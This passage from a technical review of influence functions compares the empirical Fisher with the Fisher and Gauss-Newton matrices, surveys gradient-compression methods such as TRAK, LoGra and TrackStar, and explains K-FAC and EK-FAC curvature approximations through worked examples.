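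*Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) makes the assumption explicit in a derivation that supports the use of E. The derivation assumes that the trained model is "perfectly calibrated", meaning that its predicted distribution equals the true one at every input. This is much stronger than the usual sense of calibration, in which predictions made with, for example, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

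To test what happens when the assumption fails, Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to 1,000 points from two equally common classes, each a Gaussian cloud in two dimensions. Logistic regression is the correct model when the two clouds have the same shape, and in that case E matched F well at the minimum. They also tried two misspecified cases, one in which one cloud was wider than the other and one in which the clouds tilted in opposite directions. In both, E was a poor approximation at the minimum, even though the models classified at least 85% of the points correctly, compared with 73% for the correct model. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that E is reliable. The failure can't be due to the residual term, which is zero in logistic regression, or to a shortage of data, since the models had only a handful of parameters.

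They ran similar tests with linear regression. In one, the noise was larger than the model assumed, which multiplies E by a constant on average and does not change F. In another, the true relationship was y = x + x²/2 plus unit noise, with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a straight line with an intercept and a slope, we calculate that F is 1 for both parameters, while E is 1.5 for the intercept and 3.5 for the slope. E is larger for the slope because the line fits worst at extreme values of x, where the slope matters most. Rescaling the whole matrix can't correct this error.

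A small model is likely to be misspecified. A more flexible network could represent the curve, but it would need more data and would be likely to memorise its training set. Kunstner and colleagues note that modern networks can fit their training sets almost perfectly. When they do, the individual gradients and E are close to zero, while the Hessian generally is not.

### What E measures correctly

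E does measure the noise in the gradients. It splits into two parts,

E = V + ḡḡᵀ,

where ḡ is the average gradient and V is the covariance of the per-example gradients around it. At a minimum ḡ is zero, so E equals V. Away from a minimum the average can dominate. In the θ² model with both targets at 4, the two gradients are identical, so the entire 72 comes from the average and none of it from noise.

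V determines how much a training step varies when the optimiser estimates the gradient from a random batch. Kunstner and colleagues suggest this may explain why optimisers based on E often work well in practice, because they shorten steps in directions where the gradient is noisy. F cannot capture this noise because it doesn't depend on the observed labels. In the clinic model, changing the small clinic's responses from ±1 to ±3 raises E but not F. The rise is an error if E is used to estimate curvature, but it correctly reflects that the responses vary more than the model assumes. The sandwich covariance, an estimate of parameter uncertainty, uses E to account for this extra variation.

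E is also attractive because it takes less computation. One backward pass per example gives the gradients for both the influence scores and E, while a one-label estimate of F needs a second backward pass and adds sampling noise. Kunstner and colleagues answer that the second pass has the same computational complexity as the first, and they recommend F in virtually all cases where the aim is to measure curvature. They suspect that people avoid F mainly because deep learning libraries don't make it convenient. Their answer is strongest for influence estimates that reuse one curvature matrix for many queries, since the extra pass is then needed only once.

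Users of E can also argue that they need only the ranking of the training examples. If E were a constant multiple of F, every score would be wrong by the same factor and the ranking would be correct. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a similar pattern for K-FAC, whose predictions correlate well with retraining results although their scale is often wrong by a large factor. Multiplying the matrix by a single correction factor made the predicted changes look reasonable but improved the evaluation scores only slightly.

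For E, this argument works when the squared residuals are unrelated to the slopes, so that the same factor applies in every direction. The factors differ mildly in the straight-line regression, where they are 1.5 and 3.5, but can differ severely in a network that has memorised some examples and not others. Damping also makes the scale matter. In the θ² model with the small residuals, the average of G is 4 and the average of E is 0.04, so damping of 0.1 raises G by 2.5% and E by 250%. In a model with many parameters, damping of that size would remove most of the relative differences between directions in E but barely change those in G.

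### Dividing out the residual

The squared residual causes the problem, so an obvious repair is to divide by it. The improved empirical Fisher of Wu and colleagues divides each outer product gᵢgᵢᵀ by ‖rᵢ‖², where rᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. Backpropagation already computes rᵢ, so the repair adds almost no computation. In the θ² model it gives 0.08/0.01 = 8 and 72/9 = 8, both correct. It recovers G exactly for any network with one output and a loss of half the squared error.

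The repair does not recover F for classifiers, because it removes the slopes without restoring the output curvature Bᵢ. In the two-label classifier with a probability of 0.9, the repaired value is 0.01/0.01 = 1, while F is 0.09. The repaired matrix is therefore about eleven times too large, whereas E was nine times too small. At a probability of 0.99, the repaired value is still 1 but F falls to 0.0099, so confidently fitted examples now have too much weight.

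Wu and colleagues tested the matrices on 15 fine-tuning tasks for the language model T5 and an image classifier. They measured how closely the direction of each training step matched that of F⁻¹ times the gradient, with damping near zero. For most of training, steps based on E matched that direction less well than the plain gradient, which uses no curvature. A one-label estimate of F did better than E, and the improved version of E did best except at the start of training.

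After training with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, T5's average test score over the language tasks was 63.1 with E, 76.5 with the sampled F and 79.3 with the improved version. The image classifier scored 31.0, 92.8 and 94.3. These figures probably exaggerate how badly E performs in practice, because users normally add damping. With well-chosen damping, E beat the plain gradient, but the best amount of damping varied greatly between tasks and stages of training. None of the tests involved influence scores, where overweighting confident examples could matter more than it does for the direction of a training step.

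In *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?*, Paka-Hegde (2026) compared only the diagonals of the two matrices on four small problems, the largest of which was a network with 692 parameters. The diagonal of E often oscillated or diverged. The improved version was steadier on three of the problems but became unstable when the inputs had very different scales. This limited evidence suggests that the improved version still needs damping.

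### Reusing Adam's squared gradients

Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each parameter. "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" describes this average as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher. Because Adam uses the training labels, the average is closer to the diagonal of E, though it does not match it exactly.

Adam averages the gradients over a batch before squaring, whereas E squares each example's gradient before averaging. The small clinic's two patients have gradients of −1 and +1. If two random draws from them make up a batch, its average gradient is ±1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its square averages 0.5. Multiplying by the batch size of 2 gives 1, the correct second moment. This correction works when the average gradient over the whole training set is close to zero. Adam's running average also includes gradients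 from earlier parameter values. At the default setting, a gradient from 1,000 steps ago still has 37% of the weight of the latest one.

Li and colleagues tested whether these differences matter in six settings covering five uses of the diagonal, including merging several trained models into one. Adam's stored average performed about as well as the diagonal of E in all six, and better than methods that used neither. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found the same when pruning 70% or 90% of the weights in OPT-125M, a small language model. Recomputing the squared gradients from up to 2,048 samples gave no consistent improvement over the values Adam had already stored.

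These results show that Adam's average is a good substitute for the diagonal of E, available without extra computation. They provide little evidence about F, because the comparison was with E, or about influence, which was not among the uses tested. Pruning and merging need only a rough measure of each parameter's importance. An influence score multiplies gradients by an inverse matrix, and a diagonal matrix leaves out every interaction between parameters.

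### Comparisons in influence estimation

*The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (Lev and Wilson, 2024) criticises earlier influence methods for relying on E alone, but its experiments compare F with the Hessian. On images of planes and cars, both matrices gave the same most influential training images, and the scores differed by less than 20% of the largest score. *Better Hessians Matter* found that more accurate curvature matrices consistently gave more accurate influence scores. This is a reason to expect E's errors to make influence scores less accurate, although the paper's comparison did not include E.

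Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared a method based on F with TRAK, an attribution method based on E, for diffusion models. They measured the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of retraining on random subsets of the data. The method based on F scored higher in every setting. Removing the examples it ranked most influential and retraining also raised the loss more than doing the same with TRAK's. However, the F method compresses the curvature with EK-FAC and TRAK uses random projections, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

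TRAK was also more sensitive to damping and often failed completely when the damping was too small, as we would expect if some directions in E are far too flat. The best damping value is hard to find because checking each candidate against the LDS requires retraining the model many times.

D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK, gets higher LDS values by replacing the diffusion loss with the squared size of the predicted noise, which is equivalent to setting every target to zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues say that this change has no theoretical motivation. The squared residuals may partly explain the improvement. With a target of zero, the residual is the entire prediction, which does not shrink as the fit improves, so well-fitted examples keep their weight in E. The change also alters the training gradients, which could matter just as much.

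In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used influence scores to find training examples whose labels they had deliberately corrupted. They compared E with the Hessian, inverted approximately by an iterative method, and with TracIn, which multiplies gradients together without a curvature matrix. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than checking examples at random.

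| Dataset | No curvature | E | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (tabular credit data) | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.650 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.637 | 0.509 | 0.640 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.656 |
| QNLI (text) | 0.543 | 0.667 | 0.501 |

E did worse than the Hessian on three of the four datasets, and on MNIST it was barely better than chance. E was clearly best on QNLI, where the Hessian was no better than chance. The QNLI result doesn't show that E would beat F, because the Hessian's failure there could come from negative eigenvalues or from the approximate inversion, and neither would affect F in the same way.

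A test with logistic regression comes closer to comparing E with F, because F and the Hessian are equal in that model. Ley and colleagues removed the 25% of HELOC training examples that each method rated least important, then retrained. Test accuracy was 57.0% with E and 70.8% with either the Hessian or no curvature matrix, so in this test using E was worse than ignoring curvature.

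## Storing and compressing gradients for every example

Influence scores require a gradient for every training example, with one entry per model parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient takes 16 GB at two bytes per entry. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model of this size on C4, a collection of 365 million passages from the web. Storing one gradient per passage would take 5.8 exabytes.

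The alternative is to recompute the gradients for each new set of queries. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) point out that this takes about as much computation as one pass of training over the whole dataset, which often costs more than $1 million for a language model. They timed EK-FAC, which recomputes the gradients, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At the measured speed, scoring a billion tokens for 256 queries would take 11,300 hours on one A100 GPU.

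If we know all the queries in advance, one pass over the training data is enough. We compute C⁻¹u for each query gradient u, keep these vectors in memory, and discard each training gradient after taking its dot product with each of them. But each C⁻¹u is as large as the model, so only a few fit in memory. Any later query also needs another pass. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that can work this way or save compressed gradients to disk.

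### The gradient of a linear layer

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a matrix of weights W. Let d be the backpropagated signal, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The weight in row j and column k multiplies the kth input and adds the result to the jth output, so the loss changes at the rate dⱼaₖ when that weight moves. For one token, the layer's gradient is therefore the outer product daᵀ. The same weights process every token, so the gradient for a whole sequence is the sum

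G = Σₜ dₜaₜᵀ.

An ordinary backward pass over a batch already computes a and d for every example before it sums their outer products. Software can record a and d at that point and recover each example's gradient without a separate pass for each.

For short sequences, the vectors are also much smaller than the gradient. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient has 16.8 million entries, while a and d together have 8,192 per token. At 2,048 tokens, the vectors take up as much space as the gradient.

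Dot products between gradients don't require forming the gradients either. If a second sequence has inputs bₛ and signals eₛ, then

⟨G, G′⟩ = Σₜ Σₛ (dₜᵀeₛ)(aₜᵀbₛ).

For example, if one token has a = (1, 2) and d = (3, −1), and another has b = (2, 0) and e = (1, 1), their gradients are [3 6; −1 −2] and [2 0; 2 0]. Multiplying these entry by entry and adding the results gives 6 − 2 = 4. The formula also gives (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* uses the case where both tokens are the same, where the gradient's squared length is ‖d‖²‖a‖².

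For long sequences, this shortcut is efficient only if we need a few dot products. With two sequences of 512 tokens, each dot product takes about 2.1 billion multiplications in the layer above. Forming each gradient takes 8.6 billion, but a dot product between two formed gradients then takes only 16.8 million.

The same structure helps when the influence score includes a curvature matrix. If V is this layer's part of C⁻¹u, arranged as a matrix, the layer's contribution to the score is Σₜ dₜᵀVaₜ. Computing this sum doesn't require forming the training gradient, and each term is the contribution of one token.

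### Random projection

To store gradients for later queries, researchers usually compress them with a random projection, which replaces the p entries of a gradient with k random weighted sums of them. The weights form a k-by-p matrix P, whose entries are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 1/k. The dot product of two projected gradients is

(Pg)ᵀ(Pg′) = gᵀPᵀPg′.

The average of PᵀP over the random draws is the identity matrix, so the projected dot product is correct on average. For two nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error is the product of their lengths divided by √k. With k = 4,096, that is 1.6% of the product of the lengths, however many parameters the model has. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a k proportional to log(n)/ε² is enough to preserve all distances among n vectors to within a fraction ε.

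However, Choe and colleagues calculate that the projection matrix P would itself take up 128 TB for an 8-billion-parameter model and k of about 4,000. Multiplying a gradient by P also takes more computation than the backward pass that produced the gradient.

### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, made random projection a standard tool for attributing predictions to training data. For a classifier, their procedure is as follows:

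1. Train several models, each on a random subset of the data.
2. For each training example, compute the gradient of the margin f = log(π/(1 − π)), where π is the probability of the correct label.
3. Project this gradient to a vector φᵢ of k numbers.
4. Add up the outer products φᵢφᵢᵀ to get a k-by-k matrix S.
5. Score each example as φ_qᵀS⁻¹φᵢ(1 − πᵢ), where φ_q is the projected gradient for the query.
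6. Average over the models and set small scores to zero.

The factor 1 − πᵢ appears because the projected gradients are gradients of an output f rather than of the loss. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and its derivative with respect to f is −(1 − π).

S sums the outer products without weights. For this loss, the GGN would weight each one by π(1 − π), and E would weight it by (1 − π)². Park and colleagues left out the GGN's weights because they found that these had little effect on the results. Apart from the projection, S is the GGN we would get with squared error on the margin. For a two-label classifier, it is also the total of the improved empirical Fisher of Wu and colleagues, so it gives confidently fitted examples the same excess weight. For diffusion models, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared their own method with a version of TRAK that projects gradients of the training loss instead of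 the margin, so its matrix is E.

### LoGra

LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, avoids the huge projection matrix by projecting a and d separately:

1. For each linear layer, choose a small matrix P_in for the inputs and another, P_out, for the backpropagated signals.
2. For each token, compute P_in aₜ and P_out dₜ.
3. Add up the outer products of these short vectors. The sum equals P_out G P_inᵀ, a projection of the full gradient.
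4. Save the result for every training example, and average the outer products of the saved gradients to get a second-moment matrix for the layer.
5. Project the query's gradient in the same way, and multiply it by the inverse of that matrix and by each saved gradient.

With 64 rows in each small matrix, the gradient of the 4,096-by-4,096 layer shrinks from 16.8 million entries to 4,096. The two matrices together have about 524,000 entries, while a dense projection to the same size would need 69 billion. Choe and colleagues implement this by adding a small bottleneck layer whose weights are all zero, so it doesn't change the model's output. The gradient of this layer is exactly the projected gradient.

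The paper calls the second-moment matrix a projected Fisher, but its sample code collects the gradients and the statistics from the same backward pass on the training text. The labels are therefore the observed ones, and the matrix is E.

Choe and colleagues also tried building P_in and P_out from the directions in which a and d vary most, which tend to have high curvature. This was more accurate than random projection for two image classifiers but did relatively poorly for GPT-2, so they used random matrices for their large models.

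### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues built TrackStar to search the whole of C4. It adds several corrections to the same kind of two-sided projection:

1. Compute the gradient of each passage's loss for all parameters except the token embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors.
2. Divide each entry by √V, where V is the optimiser's running average of that entry's squared gradient.
3. Project the result to 65,536 numbers.
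4. Compute the second-moment matrix of the projected training gradients, R_train, and that of the projected query gradients, R_query. Mix them as R = μR_query + (1 − μ)R_train.
5. Multiply each projected gradient by R^(−1/2) and scale it to length 1.
6. Take the dot product of the query's vector with each training passage's vector.

R_train is E for the rescaled gradients. Chang and colleagues describe it as a Gauss-Newton approximation, and *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls an average outer product of loss gradients a GGN approximation. Both compute the gradients with the observed labels, so "GGN" in this literature often means E.

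After mixing, R no longer estimates the curvature of the training loss. Chang and colleagues set μ to 0.90 or 0.99 to suppress about 1,000 directions the queries share, such as those reflecting the prompt's wording. This helps find passages about a particular fact, but it makes the score depend on which other queries are in the set.

Dividing by √V keeps a few very large gradient entries from dominating the random sums in the projection. Without the projection, the division would not matter, because inverting R would exactly undo it.

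### Working with an N-by-N matrix

For a small training set, we can avoid both the projection and the p-by-p matrix. Let A be the matrix whose N rows are the per-example gradients, so that E = AᵀA/N, and let K = AAᵀ be the N-by-N matrix of their dot products. The Woodbury identity expresses the large inverse through a small one:

(E + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)[I − Aᵀ(K + NλI)⁻¹A].

Let q be the vector of dot products between the query's gradient and each training gradient. Applying the identity to all the training gradients at once gives a simple result: the predicted changes in the query's loss, which are the influence scores divided by N, are the entries of

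(K + NλI)⁻¹q.

In the clinic model, the two patients at the small clinic have gradients of −1 and +1, so their block of K is [1 −1; −1 1]. The new patient's gradient is −1, so q is (1, −1) for these two patients and zero for the rest. With negligible damping, the solution is 0.5 for the patient whose response was +1, which matches the earlier prediction.

This gives the same scores as inverting the damped E directly. We can build K one layer at a time, adding each layer's dot products to K and then discarding that layer's gradients. For the GGN, the rows of A are the gradients of the outputs, weighted by the square root of the loss's curvature, so K has a row for every output of every example.

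The number of examples limits the method. At four bytes per entry, K takes up 400 MB for 10,000 examples but about 530 petabytes for C4. The method therefore suits fine-tuning datasets rather than pretraining datasets.

### Projection mixes steep and flat directions

Preserving dot products isn't enough to preserve influence scores, because the inverse curvature weights flat directions much more than steep ones. Suppose we compress each of the clinic model's gradients to one number by adding its two entries. The projected curvature is 0.98 + 0.02 = 1, so the score for the patient at the small clinic falls from 50 to 1. A patient at the large clinic whose response is 1 above the average also gets a score of 1, although that patient has no effect on the query.

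Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, work out how large k has to be. Without damping, k must be at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which is often close to the number of training examples. Below that, no bound on the relative error can hold for all gradients. With damping, k needs to be proportional to the effective dimension

d_λ = Σ h/(h + λ),

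where the sum runs over the eigenvalues h. This is MacKay's count of the parameters that the data determine. Directions much flatter than λ add almost nothing to it, because damping already dominates them. The required k also grows as 1/ε² for an error of ε. For two-sided projections like LoGra's, the guarantee needs a total size that grows as 1/ε⁴, so some of the saving in computation goes on extra dimensions.

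Projection causes a further error for new queries. Part of a query's gradient may lie in directions that no training gradient shares. That part should contribute nothing to the score, but projection mixes it with the other directions and gives it a non-zero contribution, which shrinks as 1/√k.

In tests with 5,000 training examples, Hu and colleagues found that a k of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough. They recommend first choosing the damping λ with a large projection, then finding how small k can be. Stronger damping typically brings the projected scores closer to the unprojected ones, but it also removes curvature information. In their tests, the scores usually predicted retraining best with intermediate damping.

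Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that projection also shrinks scores unequally. The score falls in proportion to k/p when the query is the training example itself, but only in proportion to √(k/p) when the query is unrelated. They measured the effect in a classifier with 200 parameters by dividing the 5th percentile of scores for related pairs by the 95th percentile for unrelated pairs. A ratio above 1 means the two groups barely overlap.

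| Dimensions kept | Related score ÷ unrelated score |
|---|---|
| 200 (no projection) | 1.49 |
| 150 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.42 |

Even where the groups remain separate, the exact ranking of the examples isn't reliable. Extrapolating the table to models with billions of parameters, where k/p is often below 0.0001, would be wrong. The main theorems of Tong and colleagues assume more examples than parameters and a well-conditioned Hessian, whereas the effective dimension of a large network can be a tiny fraction of p.

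### Leaving out parameters

A simpler way to compress gradients is to keep only some of their entries. Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, keep a random subset, which needs no projection matrix. They tested this by looking for deliberately mislabelled examples in text datasets, using a model fine-tuned with small LoRA adapters. On three of the datasets, the detection scores were 0.825, 0.791 and 0.791, compared with 0.832, 0.794 and 0.807 for the original calculation. Gaussian projection did about equally well. Zhang and Amiri also derive a smaller worst-case error bound for their method than for Gaussian projection, but this doesn't show that the actual error is smaller.

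Many studies keep gradients for only certain layers. The score then estimates what would happen if only those layers could change. In the clinic model, keeping only parameter a would give every patient at the small clinic a score of zero. Choe and colleagues cite evidence that a subset of layers doesn't capture an example's full influence. The restriction is harmless if training changed only those parameters, as when Bergson collects gradients for the LoRA adapters of a model fine-tuned with LoRA.

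### Normalising changes the question

Examples with very large gradients, such as long or repetitive passages, can score highly for almost every query. TrackStar prevents this by scaling each vector R^(−1/2)g to length 1, which makes the score a cosine. The vector's original length is the square root of the example's influence on itself, so scaling divides the ordinary score by that square root. Choe and colleagues also normalise by self-influence when they search for influential text.

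The cosine no longer predicts the effect of removing an example. If two patients at the large clinic have responses 3 and 0.1 above the average, removing the first has 30 times the effect of removing the second, but their cosines with any query are identical. A sum of cosines therefore has no clear meaning as a prediction of the effect of removing a group. Wei and colleagues derive the plain dot product as an approximation to the effect of further training without an example, and mention the cosine only as a variation. Sindlinger and colleagues normalised all their scores, so they tested relative influence rather than predicted changes in loss.

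In practice, normalising gradients can still help find examples with large effects. Chang and colleagues took one training step on each of the top passages for a fact and measured how much the fact's probability rose. The average rise was 1.95% for passages ranked by cosine and 0.04% for those ranked by dot product, which suggests that much of the variation in gradient length was noise.

### Measured costs and accuracy

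LoGra's saved gradients took up 3.5 TB for the billion tokens that would have taken EK-FAC 11,300 GPU hours. At the speeds Choe and colleagues report, saving these gradients takes about 59 hours, and scoring 256 queries then takes less than two hours. In retraining tests on smaller models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

TrackStar's compressed gradients for C4 took up 87 TB, roughly 60,000 times less than the full gradients. For models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, accuracy had nearly stopped improving at 65,536 dimensions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was still rising, but Chang and colleagues did not have space to store more.

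Quirke and colleagues compared methods in Bergson by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retraining it 400 times on subsets of the data. TrackStar, with gradients compressed to 1,024 dimensions for each part of the network, had an LDS of 0.184, and EK-FAC, with uncompressed gradients, had 0.257. They consider TrackStar's score consistent with its compression, though the two methods also differ in their curvature matrices and in normalisation. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run instead of using the curvature at the end, reached 0.983, so compression is not the main source of error in this test.

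## Kronecker-factored curvature and its eigenvalue correction

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, simplifies the structure of the curvature matrix while keeping every parameter separate, whereas random projection shrinks the matrix by mixing parameters. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, developed K-FAC to speed up training, following an earlier proposal by Heskes (2000). EK-FAC, a version with corrected eigenvalues, is now a common choice for influence scores in language models. For example, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used it on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

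### From one huge block to two small factors

K-FAC uses the fact that a linear layer's gradient for one example is daᵀ, where a is the layer's input and d is the backpropagated signal. It approximates the Fisher matrix F in four steps:

1. Keep the entries of F that pair two weights from the same layer, and set all the others to zero. This is the block-diagonal approximation, with one block per layer.
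2. Write each block as an average of Kronecker products. The Kronecker product A ⊗ S replaces each entry of A with that entry times the whole matrix S. If we stack the columns of daᵀ into one long vector, its outer product with itself is aaᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ, so the block is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ.
3. Replace this average with the Kronecker product of two averages, A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ddᵀ.
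4. Invert the two factors separately, because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. If V is the layer's part of a gradient, arranged as a matrix, the inverse curvature times the gradient is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

The signals d have to come from labels drawn from the model. With the training labels, the same steps approximate the empirical Fisher E.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has 10¹² entries and takes 4 TB at four bytes each. A and S have a million entries each and together take 8 MB. Inverting the block takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations, compared with about 2 × 10⁹ for the two factors. Almost all of the saving comes from step 3. In a network with ten such layers, dropping the blocks between layers reduces the matrix from 10¹⁴ entries to 10¹³, whereas the Kronecker factors reduce it to 20 million.

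### What the blocks between layers contain

Weights in different layers can have the same effect on the output, and the blocks between layers represent this overlap. In the two-weight network f = w₂ReLU(w₁x), for example, G is [1 1; 1 1], which has no curvature in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. The block-diagonal version is [1 0; 0 1], which has a curvature of 1 in every direction. Using it in an influence estimate amounts to assuming that the data determined each weight separately.

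For influence, the structure of F's inverse matters more than the structure of F itself. Martens and Grosse found that the inverse was approximately block-diagonal or block-tridiagonal (only neighbouring layers interact), although F was not. They also developed a block-tridiagonal version of K-FAC.

The block-diagonal approximation has some theoretical support in models with many outputs. *Better Hessians Matter* cites a proof that the blocks between layers shrink relative to the blocks within layers as the number of classes grows. This would support using the approximation for language models, which have large vocabularies. But the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initial weights, so it doesn't establish the result for a trained transformer.

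### The independence assumption

Step 3 is exact when products of two of the layer's inputs are uncorrelated with products of two of the signals backpropagated to it, which is true if the inputs and signals are independent. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and doubt that it becomes exact under any realistic assumptions, though they found it fairly accurate in a small digit classifier.

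The approximation A ⊗ S is exact for a network of linear layers trained with squared error, because the typical size of the signals is the same for every input when we draw the labels from the model. The clinic model is such a network with a single layer. Its input is (1, 0) for a patient at the large clinic and (0, 1) for one at the small clinic, so A has 0.98 and 0.02 on its diagonal, S is 1, and A ⊗ S equals F.

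Even a linear classifier can break the assumption. Suppose a logistic regression predicts whether a patient recovers, again from the clinic alone. At a large clinic, 45 of 90 patients recovered, and at a small clinic, 9 of 10 did. The model's recovery probabilities π are 0.5 and 0.9, so the average squared signals, π(1 − π), are 0.25 and 0.09.

| | Large clinic | Small clinic |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 | 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 |
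| K-FAC | 0.9 × 0.234 = 0.211 | 0.1 × 0.234 = 0.023 |

K-FAC applies the overall average squared signal, 0.234, to both clinics. Its curvature for the small clinic is therefore 2.6 times too large, and the influence scores between that clinic's patients are 2.6 times too small. In a deep network, the same error can occur when the inputs that activate certain units also tend to produce unusually large or small signals.

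### Measuring the eigenvalues instead of multiplying them

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, introduced EK-FAC to correct this kind of error. An eigenvector of A ⊗ S combines one eigenvector of A with one of S, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. These eigenvectors form the Kronecker eigenbasis, a set of perpendicular directions for the layer's weights. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one:

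1. Compute A and S as in K-FAC, and put their eigenvectors in the columns of two matrices, U_A and U_S.
2. Go through the data again and rotate each example's gradient V into the eigenbasis by computing U_SᵀVU_A.
3. Square every entry of the rotated gradient and average over the examples. Each average is the second moment along one direction, and it replaces the product of eigenvalues.
4. To apply the inverse to a query gradient, rotate it in the same way, divide each entry by the matching second moment plus the damping λ, and rotate the result back.

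K-FAC with damping can also use the last step, with the product of eigenvalues replacing the second moment. For the 1,000-by-1,000 layer, K-FAC derives a million eigenvalues from 2,000 numbers, whereas EK-FAC measures all million. Measuring them raises storage from 2 million to 3 million numbers and requires a second pass over the data. In the recovery example, the eigenbasis consists of the two clinics' parameters, so EK-FAC measures eigenvalues of 0.225 and 0.009 and matches F exactly.

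George and colleagues prove that these second moments are the best possible eigenvalues for the given directions, measuring error by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). A rotation doesn't change this norm, so the error can be measured in the eigenbasis. There, the second moments are exactly the diagonal entries of the true block, so EK-FAC has no error on the diagonal, and no choice of eigenvalues can change the error off the diagonal. EK-FAC is therefore never further from the true block than K-FAC.

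They also caution that a closer approximation in Frobenius norm doesn't guarantee a closer inverse. An error of 0.01 in an eigenvalue counts equally in the norm whether the true eigenvalue is 10 or 0.01, but it changes the inverse of 10 by only 0.1% and can halve the inverse of 0.01.

### Why the correction cannot fix the directions

EK-FAC still takes its eigenvectors from A and S, so they are the same as K-FAC's. If the true block has different eigenvectors, it has off-diagonal terms in this eigenbasis, which EK-FAC cannot represent because it only rescales each direction separately.

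For example, take a layer with two inputs and one output, followed by a ReLU. Half of the examples have the input (2, 1), which activates the unit and gives an average squared signal of 2. The others have the input (2, −1), which leaves the unit off, so no signal returns. The true block and the two factors are

F = [4 2; 2 1], A = [4 0; 0 1], S = 1.

The eigenvectors lie along the two weight axes. The second moments along them are 4 and 1, the same as K-FAC's eigenvalues, so the correction changes nothing. But the true curvature is zero along (1, −2), because changing the weights in that proportion doesn't affect the output when the unit is on. Both approximations give that direction a curvature of 1.6.

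How well EK-FAC works therefore depends on how nearly independent the gradient's components are in the eigenbasis. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, George and colleagues found that these components were much less correlated in the eigenbasis than in the original parameters. They also tracked one layer of a larger network during training while keeping the eigenbasis fixed. K-FAC's eigenvalues soon diverged from the true ones, while EK-FAC's stayed much closer because they could be measured again at every step with little compute. This second result matters less for influence, where we compute the curvature once, at the end of training. Both tests used the training labels, so the matrix they approximated was E.

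### Weights shared across tokens

A transformer applies the same weights to every token, and attention passes information between tokens. The loss on one token can therefore depend on a layer's output at several positions. The gradient of that loss with respect to the layer's weights is a sum of Kronecker products, one for each position, and the outer product of that sum contains cross terms between positions. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of reducing this outer product to a single pair of factors.

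K-FAC-expand drops the cross terms and treats every position as a separate example, which the tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) describes as flattening the sequence into the batch. K-FAC-reduce averages the inputs and sums the signals over the positions, then takes the outer products once per sequence.

Suppose a single weight affects one loss through two positions, with an input of 1 at both. If the signals are 1 and 1, the total slope is 2 and the squared slope is 4, but K-FAC-expand gives 1 + 1 = 2. If the signals are 1 and −1, the total slope and its square are 0, but K-FAC-expand still gives 2. K-FAC-reduce gives the correct values of 4 and 0 here, but only because the inputs are the same at both positions.

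K-FAC-expand is meant for models with a separate loss for each token, such as language models, and K-FAC-reduce for models with one loss for the whole input, such as image classifiers that average over all positions before predicting. Eschenhagen and colleagues prove that each is exact within a layer for linear networks of the matching kind with squared error. The K-FAC-expand result does not hold even for very simple transformers, because attention mixes the positions. Published work on language models has nevertheless used K-FAC-expand, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues chose it for diffusion models.

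The theory doesn't reliably predict which version works better in practice. Eschenhagen and colleagues used both to choose the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for an image classifier with one loss per image. Their method used a Laplace approximation, which depends directly on the curvature's accuracy. The theory favors K-FAC-reduce in this setting, and it took about half as long as K-FAC-expand. But K-FAC-expand gave a better test loss, 0.42 compared with 0.70, or 0.24 compared with 0.35 when the training images included altered copies. They found little difference between the two versions when training a vision transformer and a graph network. On a small GPT-2 implementation, K-FAC-reduce took 70% as long as K-FAC-expand. They did not test influence scores.

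### Which step costs the most accuracy

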